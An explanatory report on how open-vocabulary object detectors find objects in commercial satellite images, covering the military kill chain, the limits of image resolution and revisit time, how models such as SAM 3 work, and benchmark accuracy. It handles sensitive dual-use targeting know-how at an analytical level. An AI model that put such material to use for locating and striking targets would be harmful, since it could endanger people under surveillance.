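# Open-vocabulary detection in satellite imagery and the falling cost of military targeting intelligence

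## Locating military forces from commercial images: the basic steps

In February 2026 MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, China, published satellite pictures of US forces at bases in the Middle East. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reported that the company had used artificial intelligence tools to label the aircraft types. MizarVision operates no satellites of its own, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, so other organisations' satellites must have taken the pictures. The United States and Israel's war with Iran (the Iran war) began on 28 February.

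Private operators sell satellite pictures of most of the Earth, which customers use to forecast harvests, map floods or find methane leaks. Satellites that track illegal fishing can often detect troop movements too, as the OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026) points out. Trained analysts used to search the pictures by eye. Later, engineers built closed-set detectors, models that find only the categories they were trained on. More recent open-vocabulary detectors find whatever kind of object a user names or shows them at the time of use. They make the search cheaper, but the search is only one part of directing a weapon at a target.

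For most of the space age, only governments could do this. According to SpaceNews, US agencies began interpreting satellite photographs in 1960, when satellites still sent exposed film back to Earth, and in 1972 two of those agencies formed a joint team that created a scale for rating how much an analyst could learn from an image. Commercial images then gradually opened the work to outsiders. In one early case, the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, helped publish commercial images of a Chinese underground submarine base that the public had not seen in its nearly three decades of existence. Until the early 2010s, only states had frequent images with detail of about a metre, according to the French research institute Ifri (2026). By 2024, the OECD reports, private operators ran 270 of the 472 Earth observation satellites in orbit, and almost anyone could order an image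 for a fee.

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is drawn from data that anyone can see or buy, such as satellite images, flight trackers and shipping data. Private firms have long combined these sources to produce market intelligence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, 2026).

### From picture to strike

A port company's search for a mobile crane in a large harbour illustrates the basic steps. First, a satellite collects an image of the harbour. A person or a detector then marks a possible crane with a box. The next step is to identify whether the object is a mobile crane, a fixed crane or a lorry with a long load. The image file contains data linking each pixel to a place on the ground, so a program can convert the centre of the box into a latitude and longitude. This location is where the crane stood when the satellite passed, so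 somebody has to check that it is still there before the company sends a driver to fetch it.

A military follows the same steps, then decides whether to attack and, if so, strikes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the sequence for targets that emerge at short notice into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and notes that it is commonly called the "kill chain". "Find" yields only a potential target. "Fix" means confirming that the object is worth attacking and locating it well enough to attack. Sensors must then track it. If they lose it, the staff must fix it again and may have to find it again. In the "target" step, the staff choose a weapon or other means, check legal and other restrictions, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. The doctrine warns that this step can take the longest.

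Software can do much of the early work by detecting objects, proposing a type for each and calculating positions. Analysts can now hardly do without that help because there are so many images. An executive at Space42, an Emirati satellite company, told David, in *The future of Earth observation*, that a radar constellation produces far more images than analysts can review in the time they have. According to the same account, trained people excel at interpreting images and classifying large objects such as buildings and ships, while algorithms that compare each pass with earlier ones consistently catch small changes that people miss. Some developers want to automate more of the steps. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, reported on a Chinese system of AI agents whose makers say it shortens analysis and overcomes obstacles without human intervention.

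The later steps require things that a cheap detector does not supply. Confirming that a vehicle is still where it was in yesterday's image requires a new image or another source of information. Deciding whether to attack requires judgement about what the object is for and what else an attack would hit, and the strike requires a weapon that can reach the location.

### What an image shows at each resolution

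The sharpest commercial optical images have a ground resolution of about 30 cm, meaning that each pixel covers a 30 cm width of ground. *商用衛星解析度達30公分 空軍基地機密無所遁形* (林, 2026) names two constellations that supply them, one belonging to the US company Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and the other to Europe's Airbus. Planet Labs, another US company, photographs the world's land every day with hundreds of small satellites, but at a resolution of 3 to 5 m.

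A 30 cm image has 100 times as many pixels as a 3 m image of the same area. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers 15 by 6 pixels at 30 cm, or 90 in all, but less than one pixel at 3 m. An airliner 40 m long still spans about 13 pixels at 3 m, enough to stand out on an empty apron.

The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which grew out of the 1972 project, lists what an analyst can make out at each level of image quality. Its bands use ground resolved distance, roughly the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart. That distance is usually larger than the width of a pixel because neighbouring objects blur together, so an image with 30 cm pixels may not fall in the 20 to 40 cm band. The examples below come from IEEE's *National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS)* (2022), which has separate columns for optical and radar images.

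| Ground resolved distance | Optical image | Radar image |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5–9 m | Detect a hospital or factory | Identify a sports stadium |
| 2.5–4.5 m | Detect a train, but not its separate cars | Identify a medium-sized railway yard |
| 1.2–2.5 m | Identify individual railway tracks | Detect all road and rail bridges |
| 0.75–1.2 m | Tell a tanker aircraft from a similar transport by its refuelling gear | Count the cars of a train |
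| 0.40–0.75 m | Identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck | Tell a small support vehicle from a tank |
| 0.20–0.40 m | Identify individual railway sleepers | Detect street lamps |

Detecting an object means noticing that something of a broad kind is present, while identifying it means naming its type, which generally takes a finer image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* lists detecting tractor-trailers, or rows of cars in a car park, in the lower half of level 3, the band from 2.5 to 4.5 m. Daily images at 3 to 5 m are therefore near the limit for road vehicles. They may show that a car park has filled up but not what is parked in it. The scale describes what trained people can see, and its columns date from 1992 to 1996, so it cannot be used to predict what a software detector will find.

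Users get round the trade-off by combining the two kinds of image. Broad, coarse coverage shows where something has changed, and a sharp image of that spot shows what it is. MizarVision's published images seem to follow this division. Pekingnology put the resolution of its base images at roughly 0.3 m and that of its ship-detection images at 3 to 5 m or 10 m. Coarser images can be enough for ships because they are large and, on open water, have little around them to confuse the search. Sharp images also allow measurement. 林 reports that analysts calculated the wingspan of a new US bomber, about 152 feet (46 m), from a commercial image taken in June 2026.

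Sharper optical images may come, but the first commercial attempt failed. Albedo, a US start-up, launched a satellite in March 2025 to take pictures at 10 cm resolution. In *Clarity-1* (2026), the company explained that overheated steering gyroscopes spoiled the imaging and that it lost contact with the satellite nine months into the mission. By then, the pictures had become sharp enough to show cars. Albedo has since stopped selling images, according to Payload's *Albedo drops its commercial imagery business*.

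### Revisit time, tasking and radar

Imaging satellites in low orbit cross a place in minutes. 林 points out that nobody sells continuous live surveillance from space. Buyers get a series of still pictures, and the revisit time is the interval between two chances to take one. Vantor advertises up to 15 visits a day from its ten satellites, but *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024), published by European Space Imaging, which promotes those satellites in Europe, limits that figure to "some locations". Even there, 15 visits spread over 12 hours of daylight would leave an average gap of 48 minutes, and cloud can make the gap much longer.

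A buyer can also choose between archive images, which may be a week or five years old, and tasking, which means ordering a satellite to take a new picture of a chosen place. Operators sell tasking with different degrees of urgency. Maxar's *RESOLUTION, ACCURACY AND SCALE* listed both adjustable collection windows for seasonal projects and guaranteed delivery of 30 cm images within a set period. Archive images are good for learning what a place normally looks like and for finding things that do not move, but only a new picture can show what is there now.

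Delivery adds further delay. Vantor says it can get an image to the ground as soon as 15 minutes after collection. Processing can add little to that, as Albedo's software posted finished snippets of its images within 30 seconds of their arrival. These are the operators' best cases, and an ordinary customer may wait much longer.

Radar satellites fill some of the gaps that night and weather leave in optical coverage. An optical camera records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works in the dark, and its centimetre-long waves pass through clouds, whose droplets scatter visible light. A small antenna would normally give a very blurred picture from orbit, so synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes received along a stretch of the satellite's path, as if one antenna had covered the whole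 stretch. In 2023 a US company released a commercial radar image with 16 cm detail, the OECD reports. Radar images are harder to read than photographs because they have no colour, metal edges glare, and tall structures appear to lean towards the satellite. Vantor sells radar images from a partner, Umbra, alongside its own optical ones, so a customer can keep watching a site overnight.

### Fixed, relocatable and moving objects

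How much a delay matters depends on what the buyer is looking for. Runways, bridges and fuel depots are fixed, so a picture from last year locates them about as well as one from this morning. Relocatable objects, such as field hospitals and construction cranes, stay in one place while they work and then move. Parked aircraft are also in this group, since they may stay on the same apron for a week or leave within the hour. Moving objects, such as lorries on a road or ships under way, have no lasting position for a picture to record.

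An object travelling at speed *v* can be anywhere within a distance *v* × *t* of its photographed position after time *t*, so the area to search grows with the square of that time. If a picture of a lorry driving at 60 km/h arrives after 15 minutes, the fastest delivery that Vantor advertises, the lorry may already be 15 km away, and the search area is a circle of about 700 square kilometres. After 48 minutes, the circle covers about 7,200 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but a satellite picture alone is rarely enough to determine where the lorry has gone.

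Military planning adds more delay. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, US air forces plan most strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. Targets that appear too late for that cycle go through a faster procedure, which may have to finish within minutes. A three-day-old picture can support a planned attack on a fuel depot, but for a vehicle it is little more than a clue about where to look next. Even a fixed place may matter only at certain times. In one example from the doctrine, planners watch a building but do not treat it as a target until a particular person, group or piece of equipment arrives.

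### When a location becomes targeting intelligence

Targeting intelligence is information precise, recent and reliable enough to direct a weapon at something. A point on a map may be too imprecise, old or unreliable for this.

Commercial operators come closest to meeting the requirement for exactness. Vantor states an accuracy of better than 5 m "CE90", which means that 90 per cent of the points in its images lie within 5 m of their true position. A 5 m error matters little for a warehouse, but it is longer than a car. Recency depends on revisit time, delivery and whether the object moves. Reliability is the hardest to buy, because a label that reads "truck" may be wrong, or the object may be a dummy. The rating scale does not list telling a tank from a three-dimensional decoy until the 20 to 40 cm band, and there only for multispectral images, which record several ranges of wavelengths separately.

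After correctly identifying an object, staff must still decide whether it is worth attacking. The U.S. Air Force holds in its doctrine that "no potential target derives its importance merely because it exists"; its importance depends on what it allows an enemy to do. The Air Force calls such features functional and warns that staff can seldom observe them directly and often have to infer them. Before an attack, staff must also establish whether the object belongs to a friend, an enemy or a neutral party, and whether striking it would be lawful.

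These are the standards of one well-equipped air force, and other attackers may accept less. A group with plenty of cheap drones and little concern for bystanders could fire at a target's last known position without checking that it is still there. Such a group might need only a labelled picture to target a fuel depot, but a labelled picture of a lorry would still be nearly useless an hour later because the lorry could have moved.

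## How a detector finds objects from a written or pictured prompt

A closed-set detector can label only the categories it was trained on. DIOR, a public collection of overhead images that researchers often use to train and test detectors, covers 20 categories, including ships, bridges and golf courses. A closed-set detector trained on DIOR therefore has only 20 possible labels. It cannot label a mobile crane as a crane, and the user cannot ask for one because the detector's only input is the image to be searched.

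Adding cranes to the categories a detector can find means more labelling and training. The usual method, which *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes, is to attach a new detection head (the last part of the network, which outputs boxes and category names) to a general image model and train it on examples. Somebody has to collect pictures of cranes and draw a box around every crane in them, because the training treats anything unmarked as background. The DIOR dataset contains 192,472 boxes around objects in 23,463 images.

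In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) timed similar work while building Meta's open-vocabulary model of the same name. Annotators took 236 seconds on average to outline every example of a named item in a photograph, and 71 seconds to confirm that an item was absent. The items were specialised foods, which the annotators often had to look up, and outlines take longer to draw than boxes. Still, at that speed one person would need about 66 hours to outline a new category in a thousand pictures. A firm that counts ships every week can justify that time, but somebody who needs a single search usually cannot. Even so, *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) reports that most detectors for overhead images remain closed-set.

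An open-vocabulary detector differs from a closed-set detector mainly in how it represents categories. The final layer of a closed-set detector stores a list of numbers for each category, fixed during training, and compares it with each part of the image. An open-vocabulary detector instead computes each list from the category's name (Yao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *VK-Det*). The user types a text prompt describing what to find, and the software computes a new list on the spot. The prompt can be as simple as "golf course" or as specific as "damaged roof with blue tarp", two examples from *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the model gets no further training for the task.

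### A shared space for pictures and words

The method depends on two networks whose outputs can be compared. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. The two vectors are unrelated until the networks are trained.

Developers align the two encoders by contrastive training on captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 pictures and their captions. The software measures the similarity of every picture to every caption, which gives 1,000 correct pairs and 999,000 wrong ones. It then adjusts both encoders to make the correct pairs more similar and the wrong pairs less similar. After many batches, pictures of golf courses have vectors close to that of the phrase "golf course", even though nobody has drawn boxes around the golf courses. OpenAI's CLIP model,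 released in 2021, made this approach standard. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3's encoders on 5.4 billion image-text pairs.

CLIP compares a caption with a whole picture, so it can recognise a harbour without showing where the cranes are. A detector has to compare the text with each part of the image. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Some developers build the text encoder into the detector and train the whole system on pictures with matching phrases. Grounding DINO, the starting point for several satellite detectors, works this way. Others transfer what a trained model such as CLIP has learned into a separate detector.

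### One search, step by step

The port company from the previous section wants to find mobile cranes in a harbour 3 km long and 3 km wide. At a ground resolution of 30 cm, the picture measures 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, far more than a detector usually takes at once. Shrinking it would blur the cranes too much to detect them, so the software cuts it into tiles. Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, used tiles of 800 by 800 pixels and moved the window 600 pixels each time, so neighbouring tiles overlapped by 200 pixels. With those settings, the harbour picture would give 17 rows of 17 tiles, or 289 tiles. The overlap is 60 m wide on the ground, so any object up to that size appears whole in at least one tile.

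The image encoder then processes each tile. SAM 3 works on images 1,008 pixels wide and divides them into a 72-by-72 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels across. The encoder computes a vector for each patch and mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing part of a crane also reflects the quay around it.

The detector next proposes regions that might contain an object. Many detectors do this with a separate network that marks anything object-like without naming it. Its proposals include known kinds of object, unknown kinds and plain background such as woodland, so later steps must sort them. SAM 3 instead uses 200 "object queries", vectors that each combine information from the tile to describe one candidate. It can therefore return at most 200 objects per tile for a given prompt, and a full car park could contain more.

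The detector compares each candidate with the prompt and scores it. A small network predicts the box around each candidate, and the detector's later layers correct the box's position in small steps. SAM 3 can also draw an exact outline.

A detector may draw several boxes around the same crane, particularly where tiles overlap. To remove the duplicates, software measures the intersection over union of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. A common rule keeps the box with the higher confidence score and deletes any other box of the same category if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5, the threshold Dabaja and Celik used for the models they compared with SAM 3.

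Finally, the software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real cranes that the search finds, but usually reduces precision, the share of detections that are cranes. Suitable values differ between models. Carion and colleagues counted only detections that scored above 0.5 when they tested SAM 3, while Dabaja and Celik chose 0.25 for Grounding DINO after lower values produced many confidently mislabelled boxes.

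### How the similarity score works

RS-MPOD, the detector that Yang and colleagues built, scores a candidate by its cosine similarity to each prompt. The probability that the candidate belongs to category *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(cos(*q*, *P*ₖ) / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(*q*, *P*ⱼ) / τ)

Here *q* is the candidate's vector and *P*ₖ is the vector of the prompt for category *k*. The sum Σⱼ runs over all the categories in the search, and *P*ⱼ is the prompt vector for category *j*. Cosine similarity, written cos(*q*, *P*ₖ), is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the given power. The temperature τ (tau) is a small positive number that controls how strongly the formula favours the best match.

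Suppose that the port company searches for three categories and that τ is 0.05. One candidate might give these invented values:

| Text prompt | Cosine similarity | Similarity ÷ τ | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile crane | 0.30 | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.63 |
| Lorry | 0.27 | 5.4 | 221.4 | 0.34 |
| Storage tank | 0.15 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 644.9, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The detector labels the candidate a mobile crane, though it also gives lorry a substantial probability. If τ were 0.01, the same similarities would give the crane 95 per cent, and if τ were 1, the three probabilities would be almost equal. A small difference in similarity can therefore produce a score of 95 per cent, which users should not read as a 95 per cent chance of being right unless somebody has checked the scores against real results.

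The formula also divides the whole probability among the listed categories, even when none of them fits. A patch of open water might have similarities of only 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, yet "mobile crane" would still score highest, at 42 per cent. If "mobile crane" were the only prompt, every candidate would score 100 per cent. Yao and colleagues add a background vector to the list so that water and woodland can be assigned to it. SAM 3 takes one concept at a time and scores each candidate on whether it matches, so categories don't compete for probability.

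### SAM 3's presence score

A yes-or-no score still leaves each candidate with two jobs. One is to establish what the object is, which often depends on the whole scene. A grey rectangle is more likely to be a shipping container in a port than in a field. The other is to establish exactly where the object lies, which depends on nearby pixels. Carion and colleagues argue that forcing each query to do both makes it worse at drawing the box, so SAM 3 splits the score into two factors:

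*p*(candidate matches) = *p*(concept appears in the image) × *p*(candidate matches, given that the concept appears)

A separate part of the network, the presence token, calculates the first factor, the presence score, once for the whole image, and all the candidates share it. If the presence score for "mobile crane" is 0.9 and a candidate's own score is 0.8, the final score is 0.72. In a tile of open sea, a crane-like shadow might also score 0.8, but a presence score of 0.05 would reduce its final score to 0.04. Training adjusts the presence token using every image, but adjusts the candidates' own scores using only images that contain the concept.

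The split is meant to reduce false detections in images without the object, and such images are common in a satellite search. Dabaja and Celik cut one collection into 9,512 tiles, and 3,462 of them contained no labelled object from any of the collection's 15 categories. The share of tiles without a particular object, such as a crane, would normally be higher.

In Carion and colleagues' own tests, on a broad mix of mostly ordinary pictures, adding the presence score brought a modest benefit. The measure of how well the model recognised whether a concept was present rose from 0.77 to 0.82. The measure of how well it located objects fell from 65.4 to 63.4, but the combined score rose by 1.5 points. Training with "hard negatives" had a larger effect. These are phrases for things that are missing from a picture but that an earlier version of the model wrongly marked. In a separate test, adding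 30 of them per image raised the recognition measure from 0.44 to 0.68.

Because the factors are multiplied, a presence token that fails to recognise a concept seen from above lowers the score of every candidate in the tile, including those with accurate boxes. A user who already knows that the object is there and only wants a count can set the presence score to 1.

### Prompting with pictures

When an object is easier to show than to name, a user can give the detector a visual prompt, which is one or more example pictures of the object, in place of words or with them. RS-MPOD computes a visual prompt from boxes drawn around examples. For each box, the software encodes the position and then samples the image features around it at several scales to produce a vector representing the example's appearance. It averages the vectors of several examples, up to 32 in Yang and colleagues' tests, and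 uses the result in the similarity formula in place of the text vector, without retraining the detector.

Averaging helps because a single example has accidental features. If the only example is a yellow crane that faces north and casts a long shadow, the search may favour other objects with those features. Averaging 32 cranes cancels out most of the accidental features and keeps the ones that cranes share. In Yang and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came from the first eight examples.

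Users can also combine example pictures with a name. RS-MPOD places the vectors for the separate parts of the name next to the picture vector, and a small trained module sets the weight of each. This worked better than averaging the word and picture vectors. The combination also beat either kind of prompt alone for familiar categories, but examples alone mostly did better for specialised ones, probably because a name that the text encoder represents poorly only adds noise.

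SAM 3, by contrast, needs examples from the image that the user is searching, as Dabaja and Celik point out, so the user has to find one crane before the model can find the rest. The user can also mark a false detection as a negative example, and the model will suppress similar ones. This suits an analyst working through one crowded picture. RS-MPOD can reuse its stored examples on new images, which is more useful for searching a large area where nobody yet knows whether there is anything to find.

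### Why overhead images are difficult

Most captioned pictures on the web show things from the ground, so the word "school" appears next to façades and windows, and "church" next to steeples, but from above both are roofs. When Dabaja and Celik used SAM 3 to sort aerial pictures into 30 kinds of scene, its presence score did not rank "church" first for any of the 240 pictures of churches, though it recognised every car park. They suggest the prevalence of captioned ground-level pictures explains the failure, but they did not examine the model's internal features, so this remains a hypothesis.

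Small objects cause trouble at several stages. In a SAM 3 tile 1,008 pixels wide, with each pixel covering 30 cm of ground, a 14-pixel patch spans 4.2 m, nearly the length of a car. The encoder has to represent the whole car and the road beneath it with one or two vectors. *DisDop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions boxes as small as 2 by 2 pixels. It notes that people use the surroundings to identify such specks, so they would take one on a road for a car but doubt that one between a running track and a tennis court was a car.

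Orientation also matters, because a lorry seen from above can point in any direction, whereas in a photograph taken from the ground its wheels are almost always at the bottom. Ordinary boxes have horizontal and vertical sides, so they fit diagonal objects badly. A ferry 200 m long and 30 m wide that lies at 45 degrees needs a box about 163 m square, and fills only 23 per cent of it. If a second ferry lies alongside with a gap of 5 m, the two boxes have an intersection over union of 0.56, and the usual rule for removing duplicates would delete one ferry's box. Some detectors avoid this by drawing rotated boxes. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenRSD, which accepts both words and pictures as prompts, can draw both rotated and ordinary boxes.

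The remaining difficulty is naming. Satellite specialists use categories that seldom appear in web captions, and the words vary between projects. DIOR has a category called "wind mill", for example, but a user may type "wind turbine". Port operators distinguish between reach stackers and straddle carriers, both of which move containers, but few photo captions use either term. Carion and colleagues report that, without further training, SAM 3 often gets fine-grained types wrong, such as types of aircraft. Some words also have two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a machine or a bird. When training labels follow both meanings of a phrase, a model tends to mark both kinds of object, so SAM 3 includes a component that learns two interpretations and picks the more likely one.

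### Adapting detectors to overhead images

Training on overhead pictures is the most direct remedy, but the labelled collections are small and cover few categories. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Locate Anything on Earth*, assembled a larger one, LAE-1M, with about a million labelled objects in roughly 1,600 categories. Most of the objects come from eight existing collections labelled by hand, but most of the categories come from a smaller part of LAE-1M that software labelled.

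The automatic process began with an earlier version of SAM, which outlines objects without naming them. It outlined regions from 32 random points in each picture, and the software kept the five or ten largest. For each region, InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, then generated a name, a confidence rating and a reason. Simple rules removed featureless regions, unrecognised objects and doubtful names. This left about 102,000 objects, at most a tenth of the collection.

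Keeping the largest regions favours roads, water and vegetation over vehicles, so the automatic labels probably expand the vocabulary more than they improve the detection of small objects. Evidence of their quality is limited. Pan and colleagues asked users to rate the labels on only ten randomly chosen images, and the users thought the names were generally better than the boxes. Adding the labels slightly improved detection in the researchers' tests.

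The collection as a whole made far more difference. Grounding DINO scored close to zero on DIOR when trained only on ordinary photographs, but scored high after training on LAE-1M. However, LAE-1M was built partly from DIOR, so the result shows that the training works for familiar categories and gives little evidence about new ones.

The names of 1,600 categories don't all fit into the text encoder, which accepts 256 word fragments at a time. Pan and colleagues therefore used only 60 names in each training step, combining the categories present in the pictures with a random selection of absent ones. Their detector, LAE-DINO, also estimates what kind of scene the picture shows and adds that estimate to the text vectors. For instance, aircraft and vehicles together suggest an airport, which makes some objects more likely than others.

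Distillation is another way to give a detector knowledge of overhead images. Developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the internal vectors of another, the teacher. Xu and colleagues used two teachers, RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP for satellite and aerial pictures that links images to words, and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, without words, and captures the local detail that RemoteCLIP is weak on. They combined the two and trained a lighter detector to imitate the result, so a search doesn't require running the large teachers.

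For small objects, they also gave the student a target that includes the surroundings, so the target for a speck on a road carries some information about the road. Before a final rescaling, the target vector is μ × (vector of the whole image) + (1 − μ) × (vector of the region), where μ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the system learns.

CLIP-style encoders crop a region to a square around its centre, which cuts the ends off long, thin objects such as bridges and ships. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues replaced each long region before distillation with large squares that took in the whole object and its surroundings, and small squares that showed part of it in detail.

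A teacher can also produce pseudo-labels, which are labels a model assigns to unlabelled pictures for use in training. CastDet, an earlier aerial detector, uses RemoteCLIP to name regions this way. The approach is cheap, but the student learns the teacher's mistakes too, and it learns only the listed categories. To get round that limit, Yao and colleagues grouped unlabelled regions by appearance and trained the detector to recognise the groups under names such as "unknown-1" and "unknown-2". When a user types a name, the software looks for the group whose vector is closest to the name's vector.

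Checking pseudo-labels seems to make a large difference. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 without food pictures, then taught it about food using three kinds of labels. Unchecked pseudo-labels helped only a little. Labels checked by other AI models did nearly as well as those checked by people, and caught up as the amount of data grew. Nobody drew or corrected outlines for the AI-checked set. The method may work less well on satellite images, which are much less like SAM 3's other training pictures than food photographs are. But it could remove much of the labelling cost that makes a new category expensive to add.

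### Detectors and chat models

Multimodal chat models, which accept pictures and reply in text, overlap with detectors but don't do quite the same job. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates them from contrastive models such as RemoteCLIP, and divides what such models do with satellite pictures into describing an image, answering questions about it and locating things in it. An answer in words is enough for someone who asks "Is this port busy?", but someone looking for cranes needs a position for each one.

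A detector returns a list of boxes with scores, and the user can raise or lower the score threshold to suit the search. A chat model writes its answer word by word and may report "about a dozen cranes" without showing which objects it counted. Some chat models, such as Gemini 2.5, can also output boxes, so the two categories overlap.

The two kinds of model can also work together. SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases with one or two attributes, so it can look for a "yellow crane" but not "the crane nearest the ferry". Carion and colleagues connected it to several chat models to handle longer requests. The chat model broke the request into short phrases, passed them to SAM 3 and checked the outlines it returned, then tried other phrases until the result fitted the request.

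## How accurate promptable detectors are on satellite images

An open-vocabulary detector accepts almost any prompt, but its accuracy depends heavily on which one. In one test, a model scored 91 out of 100 for "airplane" and 0 for "airport". Scores also depend on whether the detector was trained on overhead images, how specific the category is, and how rare the object is in the area searched.

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a detector's boxes with boxes that annotators drew. The F1 score combines precision and recall at one confidence threshold:

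F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low precision or low recall pulls the F1 score down, so a detector with 90 per cent precision and 10 per cent recall has an F1 of only 18 per cent. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. AP50 counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. A stricter version averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Mean AP is the average over all categories.

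### Five general detectors and 80 categories

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, January 2026) tested five detectors trained mainly on ground-level photographs, without training them further. The test set combined four public collections of satellite and drone pictures, with 3,592 images and 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. A detection counted as correct if its box covered at least 70 per cent of the object, however large the box was.

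OWLv2, the best of the five, found 24.7 per cent of the objects. It made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 false ones, so 31.3 per cent of its detections were correct. These two percentages give an F1 score of 27.6 per cent. Tsourveloudis calls the share of detections that were wrong, 69 per cent, the "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of places without the object that a detector marks anyway, which can be far smaller.

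The other detectors missed much more. LLMDet, which came second with an F1 of 12.5 per cent, missed over 92 per cent of the objects. YOLO-World and YOLOE, two detectors designed to run at live video speeds, had F1 scores below 4 per cent.

Tsourveloudis also tried different prompts on one of the five, Grounding DINO:

| Prompt | Correct detections | False detections | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
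| All 80 categories together | 218 | 1,748 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Only categories present in the image, together | 2,650 | 1,151 | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Only categories present, one at a time | 3,409 | 2,233 | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| The same, with "Aerial view of" before each name | 2,014 | 160 | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Shortening the list of categories from 80 to only those present in each image, an average of 3.2, raised F1 about fifteenfold. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between categories is the main obstacle. The full list makes such confusion likely because it includes "vehicle" alongside "passenger car" and "small car", and separates working chimneys from idle ones.

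The conclusion seems too strong, however. Grounding DINO still missed 96 per cent of the objects when given the right categories and no competing names, so confusion between names cannot explain most of the failure. The short lists also came from the images' correct labels, which a real user would not have. Someone looking only for cranes does have a short list, but will search many images without cranes, and the short-list test never included a category that was absent from the image.

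Rewording the prompts did not help much either. Adding "Aerial view of" raised precision to 93 per cent, but only because the detector marked so few objects. Adding synonyms lowered the number of correct detections and the F1 score. Tsourveloudis suggests that some synonyms brought in unwanted meanings. For example, "vessel" can also describe a storage tank.

### SAM 3 with a word and with an example

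Meta's SAM 3 does better than these detectors, but only slightly when it is prompted with text alone. In July 2026, Dabaja and Celik reported that with category names as prompts, its mean AP on the 20-category DIOR collection was 11.67 on the stricter measure, compared with 9.40 for the strongest version of OWLv2. When the researchers instead drew a box around one example of each category, SAM 3 scored 67.35.

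The average for text hides enormous differences between categories:

| Category in DIOR | AP50 with a text prompt |
|---|---|
| Airplane | 91.4 |
| Stadium | 55.7 |
| Tennis court | 45.5 |
| Storage tank | 38.2 |
| Vehicle | 32.0 |
| Ship | 21.9 |
| Bridge | 3.1 |
| Windmill | 1.0 |
| Airport | 0 |

Searching by name is therefore usable for aircraft but almost useless for bridges. Dabaja and Celik suggest that a sprawling, varied place such as an airport has no compact shape for the word to match, but they did not test this. On the stricter measure, SAM 3 scored 77.9 for aircraft that were large in the image and 44.0 for small ones. It also drew "airplane" boxes around wind turbines, whose blades look rather like wings from above.

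The score of 67.35 is not comparable with the 11.67 for text, because the example revealed part of the answer. Dabaja and Celik picked the example at random from the labelled objects in the image being searched, and they included that object in the score. In an image with only one airport, the example is the complete answer, and the stricter score for airports rose from 0 to 92.4. An example can also exist only for a category that is present, so the model never had to reject an absent one. In the text test, by contrast, it had to search for all 20 categories in every image.

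Removing text detections for absent categories raised the text score only to 13.11, so those false detections explain little of the gap. An example also shows the detector one correct answer. That advantage is harder to isolate, but it should shrink when an image contains many objects. Vehicles, which often appear in groups, scored 21.5 with text limited to the categories present and 33.9 with an example. Dabaja and Celik also tested outlines on iSAID, which has about 234 labelled objects per original image, compared with about 8 in DIOR. The equivalent scores there were 12.7 and 32.8. An example still helped, but it multiplied the score by 1.6 for vehicles and 2.6 on iSAID, compared with more than 5 on DIOR as a whole.

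Because the analyst must first find one object in each picture, the higher scores reveal little about a search across thousands of new ones.

### Training on overhead images

Detectors trained on overhead images do far better on DIOR than general detectors. The next table combines Dabaja and Celik's text-prompt results for general detectors with results that Yang and colleagues published in February 2026 for detectors trained on overhead images.

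| Detector | Main training images | AP50 on DIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, base version | General | 4.3 |
| OWLv2, strongest version | General | 15.9 |
| SAM 3 | General | 16.8 |
| OpenRSD | Overhead | 76.7 |
| RS-MPOD | Overhead | 81.3 |
| Grounding DINO, trained on LAE-1M | Overhead | 83.6 |
| LAE-DINO | Overhead | 85.5 |

Grounding DINO scored 4.3 without training on overhead images and 83.6 with it, although the two versions may differ in other ways. Tests of general detectors alone therefore greatly understate how well software can find objects in overhead images.

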